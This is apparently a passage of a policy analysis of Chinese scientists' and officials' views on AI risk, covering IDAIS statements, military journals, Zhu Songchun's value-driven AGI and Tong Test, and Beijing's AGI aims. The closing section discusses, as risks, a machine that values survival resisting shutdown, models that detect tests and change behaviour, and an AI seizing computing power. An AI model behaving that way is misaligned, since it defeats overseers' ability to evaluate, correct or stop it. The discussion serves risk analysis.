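Zhang Yaqin has similar concerns but a different timetable. According to Yicai's *10% of AI Budget Should Be Earmarked for Risk, Tsinghua Professor Says*, he told a Beijing forum in March 2024 that the risk from AI models was still manageable but would rise rapidly once AI extended into physical and biological systems. In his June essay, he repeated his call to spend a tenth of investment in large models on risk research. He also proposed red lines that would bar AI systems from copying or improving themselves without explicit human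 approval and help, and from taking actions that improperly increase their own power.

In 2023 Zhang helped found the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists. The fifth meeting, in London in April 2026, produced a statement. His institute, Tsinghua AIR, published it in Chinese and English in *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026). The participants expected that within a year groups or individuals with minimal resources would gain some cyberattack capabilities that only states used to have. They discussed biological misuse next, and mentioned loss of control only near the end, as one of the "risks ahead".

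The London statement therefore presents misuse as more urgent than loss of control. But the organisers had convened the meeting to discuss AI-enabled attacks. Zhang had also signed a statement from the same series about keeping advanced AI aligned and under human control, which appears in *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*. The agenda of each meeting strongly influenced which risk its statement put first. Zhang's remarks over two years are consistent with a simpler view, that misuse is coming first and loss of control may follow as systems gain autonomy.

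### Who the warnings are for

Some American analysts doubt that China has any such debate at home. Thomas Mahnken, of a Washington defence think tank, told a congressional hearing in June 2025 that he suspected there was "no parallel conversation going on in the PRC". On that view, Chinese scientists' warnings are meant for foreigners, perhaps to encourage American laboratories to slow down.

Some of the warnings do fit this description. Zeng gave the Security Council speech in English to diplomats, and the state-run *Global Times* published it the next day. Tsinghua I-AIIG's *US and Chinese Scholars Warn of Existential AI Risks on Capitol Hill* (2026) describes an April 2026 event where Zeng and Xue Lan, a Tsinghua dean, joined Senator Bernie Sanders to warn that AI could become uncontrollable. The London statement was also originally in English.

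The Chinese-language statements are harder to dismiss as an attempt to mislead Americans. Zeng's *Wenhui Bao* interview came two months before his UN speech. His *People's Daily* interview ran in Chinese on 9 January 2026, more than a month before the English version, China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026). Logogram found that most of the statements it collected from Huang, Zhang Bo and a third scientist, Zhou Bowen, were in Chinese on local platforms. Many were speeches to entirely Chinese audiences and were not promoted abroad.

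Publication in China shows a domestic debate exists, but is weaker evidence of why people take part in it. Logogram suspects that some experts comment on safety partly to join a global class of farsighted technologists. It chose its three scientists because they were unusually vocal, so they are not a representative sample of their profession. Politics may help explain why *People's Daily* wanted the Zeng interview. In it, he praises China's proposals for global AI governance, and his interviewer accuses some developed countries of racing toward superintelligence with the accelerator "pressed to the floor".

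Other Chinese writers treat talk of extinction as an American strategy. An essay on the website of Tsinghua CISS, the university's centre for international security, argues that the American emphasis on "existential risks" from "frontier models" draws attention to Silicon Valley's systems and makes its companies essential partners in controlling them. Both this essay and Zeng's interview were published, which suggests that Beijing has not imposed a single position on the subject.

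### What defence writers fear

Foreign audiences matter less in military journals, whose authors write mainly for other Chinese specialists. For *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024), the CSET researcher Sam Bresnick read 130 Chinese-language articles from 2020 to 2022 and closely studied the 59 that discussed obstacles to military AI. People affiliated with the People's Liberation Army (PLA) or its academies wrote 20 of the 59, defence-industry researchers wrote 16, and academics at civilian universities wrote 12. The other 11 had authors with no stated affiliation or with looser ties.

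Many of these authors distrust the technology. They worry that commanders won't be able to explain an AI system's recommendations, that an enemy could fool it with doctored inputs, and that it cannot tell soldiers from civilians. Some fear that losing control of such systems could escalate a conflict. One article warns that humans may not be able to control AI completely, which could endanger society. Another worry is that AI-enabled equipment will reach terrorists. Bresnick later wrote more starkly, in an article quoted in CSET's *Could AI Lead to the Escalation of Conflict?*, that many Chinese defence experts feared "rapid, uncontrollable, and potentially catastrophic" escalation, even to nuclear war.

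His search terms partly explain why escalation is so prominent. He looked for articles that paired AI or machine learning with "deterrence", "nuclear weapons" or "strategic stability", and for articles that paired AI with "weapon". Anyone writing about nuclear stability is likely to discuss escalation. He gives examples of each concern but doesn't count how many authors raise it, so readers can't tell from his review whether misuse or loss of control is the more common worry. The articles also stop at the end of 2022, before LLMs became central to the debate.

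These authors want commanders to keep control of weapons in a crisis. They say little about what Zeng fears, an AI that pursues its own goals. Despite their doubts, most want China to develop military AI because they believe it offers the PLA its best chance of catching up with the United States. Many of their proposals are for better data, testing and standards to make the weapons trustworthy enough to use. Bresnick does not claim that the PLA's leaders share these worries, and he warns that censorship may have kept franker articles out of print.

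## What China's AGI programmes suggest about values and control

China funds research on machines that would act on built-in values, and CSET's analysts suspect that its reasons are partly political. At the end of *Chinese Critiques*, Hannas and colleagues write that pragmatism "likely also motivates" state support for designs that avoid two problems with LLMs, which are hard to control and, because their workings are opaque, hard to censor. If so, the funding reflects fears of both losing control of AI and allowing forbidden speech, and an outsider can't easily tell which matters more.

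The evidence for this motive is thin. The passage cites a technical paper on steering a model's text, a newspaper article by the American critic Gary Marcus, and China's chatbot rules. None of these sources includes a Chinese official explaining why the state funds alternatives to LLMs. LLMs have also proved easier to censor than the argument implies. Chinese companies already train chatbots to pass the state's content tests, and two of the three chatbots that the China Media Project asked about Uyghur culture gave stock official replies.

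### Zhu Songchun's value-driven AI

Hannas and colleagues examine Zhu Songchun's alternative most closely. Zhu sets three requirements for a general AI. It must handle unlimited tasks, including ones nobody defined in advance. It must have enough autonomy to set its own tasks. And it must be driven by values, unlike today's large models, which are driven by data.

*The Tong Test* (Peng, Han and colleagues, 2024), a paper by Zhu's team on its test for AGI, explains how these requirements fit together. It defines a task as an initial set and a target set of world states, with the states in each set treated as equivalent. The task of filling a cup starts in any state where the cup is empty and ends in any state where it is full. The possible states form a continuous space, so there are infinitely many tasks and nobody can list them all for the machine. The machine has to choose its own tasks,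 and values give it a way to do so. In the paper's example, hunger gives a monkey the goal of picking bananas. Physics stops it from jumping two metres to reach them, so it climbs the tree.

"Value" has a narrower meaning in reinforcement learning, which trains AI by trial and error. There, the value of a state is the reward an agent can expect from it. Zhu's team wants lasting preferences that hold whatever the task, such as tidiness over mess or cooperation over competition.

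The test places an AI in simulated scenes and scores it on six dimensions. Five are abilities: vision, language, reasoning, movement and learning. The sixth is values. To test it, examiners set no goal and watch what the machine does. If a cup stands dangerously near the edge of a table, for example, a machine that values safety should move the cup without being told to. Hannas and colleagues list five levels of values: a basic and an advanced level for the self, a basic and an advanced level for society, and one level for the group. The scale starts with survival needs and draws on psychological theories such as Maslow's hierarchy of needs. Zhu's prototype is TongTong, a simulated little girl. In the abstract of an ICLR conference talk, *Framework, Prototype, Definition and Benchmark*, he describes her as "driven by her own value system".

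Hannas and colleagues see three purposes in the proposal. The first is generality, because Zhu thinks an AI without values has no motive to explore and learn. The second is safety, because an internal requirement to behave well would replace the "largely unworkable" guardrails on LLMs. The third is to reassure China's leaders, who, they say, fear that large models will "subvert the autocracy". Hannas and colleagues write that an AI with "socialist Party values" would reinforce state ideology, "potentially forever".

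### Whose values

Zhu himself argues for generality and safety. He has said that people fear AI because they distrust large models, and that trust depends on shared values as well as ability. Hannas and colleagues infer the claim about Party values and give no source for it. The closest remark they quote is Zhu's statement that large models must understand human values before people can rely on them in "important areas related to the national economy and people's livelihood". Zhu is describing where people might use AI, but Hannas and colleagues turn this into a claim that the values are meant to ensure that what the system learns "meets the needs of the nation and the people".

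Four months later, *Wuhan's AI Development* (Hannas, Chang and Chou 2025) stated the inference as fact. It describes AI "imbued with the Chinese Communist Party's pre-defined values" and says developers inject these values partly to "advance and safeguard the CCP's priorities". The endnote to that claim cites only *Chinese Critiques*, which leads back to the unsourced inference, and the Tong test paper, which doesn't mention the Party. Peng and colleagues want an AGI to follow the values of human society "rather than the values of specific individuals or organizations".

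The inference may still be right. Peng and colleagues were writing in English for a scientific journal, where they had little reason to advertise Party values. A national research programme paid for their work, Zhu sits on a state advisory body, and any public chatbot built on his ideas would have to satisfy rules that put "core socialist values" first. The Jamestown Foundation (2025) also expects success to bind AGI models to "Party-state governance". These are good reasons to think officials would demand such values in a finished product, but they don't show that anyone has built those values in.

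### The Wuhan simulator

Hannas and colleagues regard Wuhan as the test bed for this approach. Two projects are based in the city's East Lake development zone. In May 2021 the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation, Huawei and the zone announced a platform to spread AI through local industry. The institute then led the founding of Wuhan AI Research, which helped develop a large model with a claimed 100 billion parameters. The partners' stated aim was "autonomously controllable AGI". The Chinese phrase translated as "autonomously controllable" usually describes technology that China can make and run without foreign suppliers, so it is weak evidence of concern about losing control of AI.

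The other project began in November 2022, when Peking University led the creation of the PKU-Wuhan Institute for Artificial Intelligence. Zhu is its chief scientist, and Wu Zhiqiang, formerly a professor at Wright State University in Ohio, is its executive director. The institute built a "large-scale social simulator", in which artificial agents interact in a virtual city. Chen Shuo, who heads a laboratory at Zhu's Beijing institute, says the simulator models a society of millions of people and simulates the long-term effects of different decisions.

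When Zhu presented version 1.0 in October 2024, he said it would combine data on individuals, groups and public services for "social governance through early warning and analysis". He expected officials to use it to manage very large cities and monitor population flows. A *Global Times* headline also mentioned public safety and the prevention of school bullying. These uses show an interest in using AI to help secure social stability, but they give little indication of whether officials see AI itself as a threat to it.

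Hannas and colleagues expect a national rollout, but some of their evidence is weak. They cite a guide from China's main science funding body as confirmation that the state backs the simulator, but the passage they quote, on realistic simulation, mentions neither Wuhan nor social governance. They also treat AgentSociety, a Tsinghua simulator whose developers used it to study the spread of inflammatory messages, as further work on the same project. But AgentSociety's agents run on LLMs. Zhu also describes his approach as being in "symbiosis" with large models, which he compares to the human subconscious. A value-driven system containing an LLM would keep some of the opacity that, according to CSET, the state wants to avoid.

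Zhu denies that the Wuhan simulator is a "city brain" or a "city digital twin", two names for the urban data systems behind China's heavily monitored "safe cities". He calls it "a general-purpose intelligent agent on a social scale". Hannas and colleagues find the connection to those systems "hard to ignore", and Chen's statement that the simulator uses digital twin technology supports them. But the shared technology doesn't show that the police use the simulator, and Hannas and colleagues cite no case of it.

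### Embodied AI and the paper counts

China's push for embodied AI is much broader than the Wuhan projects. In *China's Embodied AI*, Hannas and colleagues trace official support from the Beijing city notice of May 2023. That November, the industry ministry published guidance on humanoid robots. In October 2024, the National Library of Standards issued a guide to grading embodied systems, with AGI as the final stage. In February 2025, Beijing announced plans to deploy about 10,000 robots and build an industry worth 100 billion yuan ($13.8 billion). Embodied intelligence entered the premier's annual work report for the first time that March, and in October the Party's Central Committee marked it for faster development. Nothing in CSET's summaries of these measures concerns safety, and "control" in the city plans refers to control of a robot's movements.

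A white paper that the Chinese Association for Artificial Intelligence issued in March 2025 lists safety twelfth among 15 research areas, the last of which is "embodied consciousness and emotion". The list may not be in order of importance, but the inclusion of safety shows that researchers recognise it as a field of work. The association's conferences suggest that this recognition is recent. The first, in March 2024, had 14 panels and none on safety. The second, a year later, had 18, including one on the *anquan* of embodied systems. Hannas and colleagues translate *anquan* as "safety and security" in the white paper but as "security" in the list of panels.

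They also counted papers on embodied AI with at least one author at a Chinese institution, from January 2022 to September 2025. Output rose steadily from the second quarter of 2023 and jumped in the second quarter of 2025. Tsinghua led with 43 papers, followed by Peking University with 26 and Zhejiang University with 17. They searched only titles and abstracts for a few phrases such as "embodied intelligence", so they would have missed robotics papers that use other terms. The team did not count how many papers dealt with safety.

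Counting AI safety papers by country is also an incomplete measure. A search for *anquan* would mix work on hacking and content control with work on runaway AI. A search for "safety" would miss Chinese papers that describe the same problem as one of controllability or trustworthiness. Neither search would find companies' unpublished tests.

Hannas and colleagues acknowledge that reading open literature gives only "a fractional view of China's AI progress". They are unsure how well skills learned in simulation carry over to the real world. They also accept that much of the embodiment research may only produce more useful robots, since embodiment "will not lead automatically to AGI".

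### AGI or practical use

Beijing may mainly want more useful robots. Kyle Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, is a prominent defender of this view. Chan (2026) told a House committee that Chinese policymakers aim to use AI as a powerful tool, not to achieve AGI. In Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*, he describes the United States as "obsessed" with a race to AGI while China runs several others. The Wire China's *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are* (2025) calls the idea that the two countries are racing to AGI "powerful, yet misleading".

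Chinese politics offers some support for this. In 2025 the founder of DeepSeek, a Chinese company that says it is pursuing AGI, met Premier Li Qiang, but the government's work report that year focused on applications. A contributor to ChinaTalk's *An anon asks the question* joked that the report's "AI+" slogan meant AI plus "literally anything but AGI". According to AEI's *China's AI Strategy*, most delegates at one of China's annual political meetings saw AGI as a distant goal, a year after some had called for an AGI "moonshot".

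Chan accepts that many Chinese companies want AGI. In a newsletter that Personal Learnings reproduces, he quotes the heads of Zhipu and Moonshot on their hopes of reaching it. ChinaTalk's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* also criticises Western observers for treating DeepSeek as the only Chinese laboratory with that aim. Chan's disagreement with Hannas and Chang is therefore about the government.

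Hannas and Chang replied to this line of argument in August 2025. China "has by no means de-emphasized its state-sponsored pursuit of AGI", according to a summary of their article quoted by Daily Planet. In *China's Embodied AI*, they and their co-authors argue that pursuing practical applications and pursuing AGI go together. A robot working in a factory also gathers the kind of experience from which they think AGI could develop, and profits from applications could pay for AGI research. They cite a precedent in Chinese brain science, where revenue from medical treatments funds work on advanced AI. They also argue that *tongyong* literally means, in part, practical use, but this point is weaker because the word can just as easily describe a versatile product.

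The two sides are partly answering different questions. Chan asks what the central government puts first, and most of the national plans favour his answer. Hannas and Chang ask whether the state still supports AGI, and Zhu's institutes and the standards guide suggest that it does. A comparison of spending on AGI and on applications would help settle the matter, but Hannas and colleagues don't provide one.

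The dispute affects how much can be inferred from the plans' omission of loss of control. Officials who mainly want AI in factories and hospitals would naturally think first about accidents, fraud and forbidden content. If they are knowingly funding machines that set their own goals, the omission looks more careless. Even on Chan's reading, officials could fear losing control of a system that somebody else builds.

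### Would built-in values keep AI under control?

Giving machines values could reduce the risk of losing control of them in situations nobody foresaw. Peng and colleagues ask whether a household robot should ignore a crying baby because nobody trained it to respond, or hand sharp scissors to a small child who asks for them. A machine with sound values might handle both cases better than one with a list of rules. Zeng Yi complains that nobody has given a superintelligence a practical reason to protect humankind, which also suggests that values could be part of the answer.

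In other ways, Zhu's requirements make the problem harder. When a machine sets its own tasks, people have no instruction to check beforehand. In the scissors example, the machine must also sometimes refuse orders, which TC260 now lists among the flaws of AI models. The value scale starts with survival needs, and a machine that valued its own survival would have a reason to resist shutdown.

The Tong test might not detect such a machine. Its examiners infer values from behaviour, and they generate new scenes each time so that a machine cannot prepare for particular ones. New scenes are little help against a model that notices the test and changes its behaviour, as some models described in TC260's latest framework did.

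Zhu's approach is also closer to current practice with LLMs than *Chinese Critiques* suggests. Hannas and colleagues write that correcting LLMs through human feedback has "no guarantee of success", and cite a study in which the same model judged the same ethical dilemma differently in different languages. But Peng and colleagues propose human feedback as one way to give an AGI its values. They also consider it "essential" to build separate systems that constrain the tasks an AGI sets itself and the actions it takes. Hannas and colleagues leave these systems out when they present values as a replacement for guardrails.

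Making a machine politically obedient would not prevent loss of control. A machine loyal to Party doctrine might refuse to help a dissident and still seize computing power to finish a job. The Party's line also changes, so a machine that held to today's doctrine "potentially forever" would eventually defy the Party's leaders. To stay in charge, the leaders would need a way to stop the machine and correct its values. The separate systems that Peng and colleagues call essential might provide one, but their paper does not explain how those systems would work.
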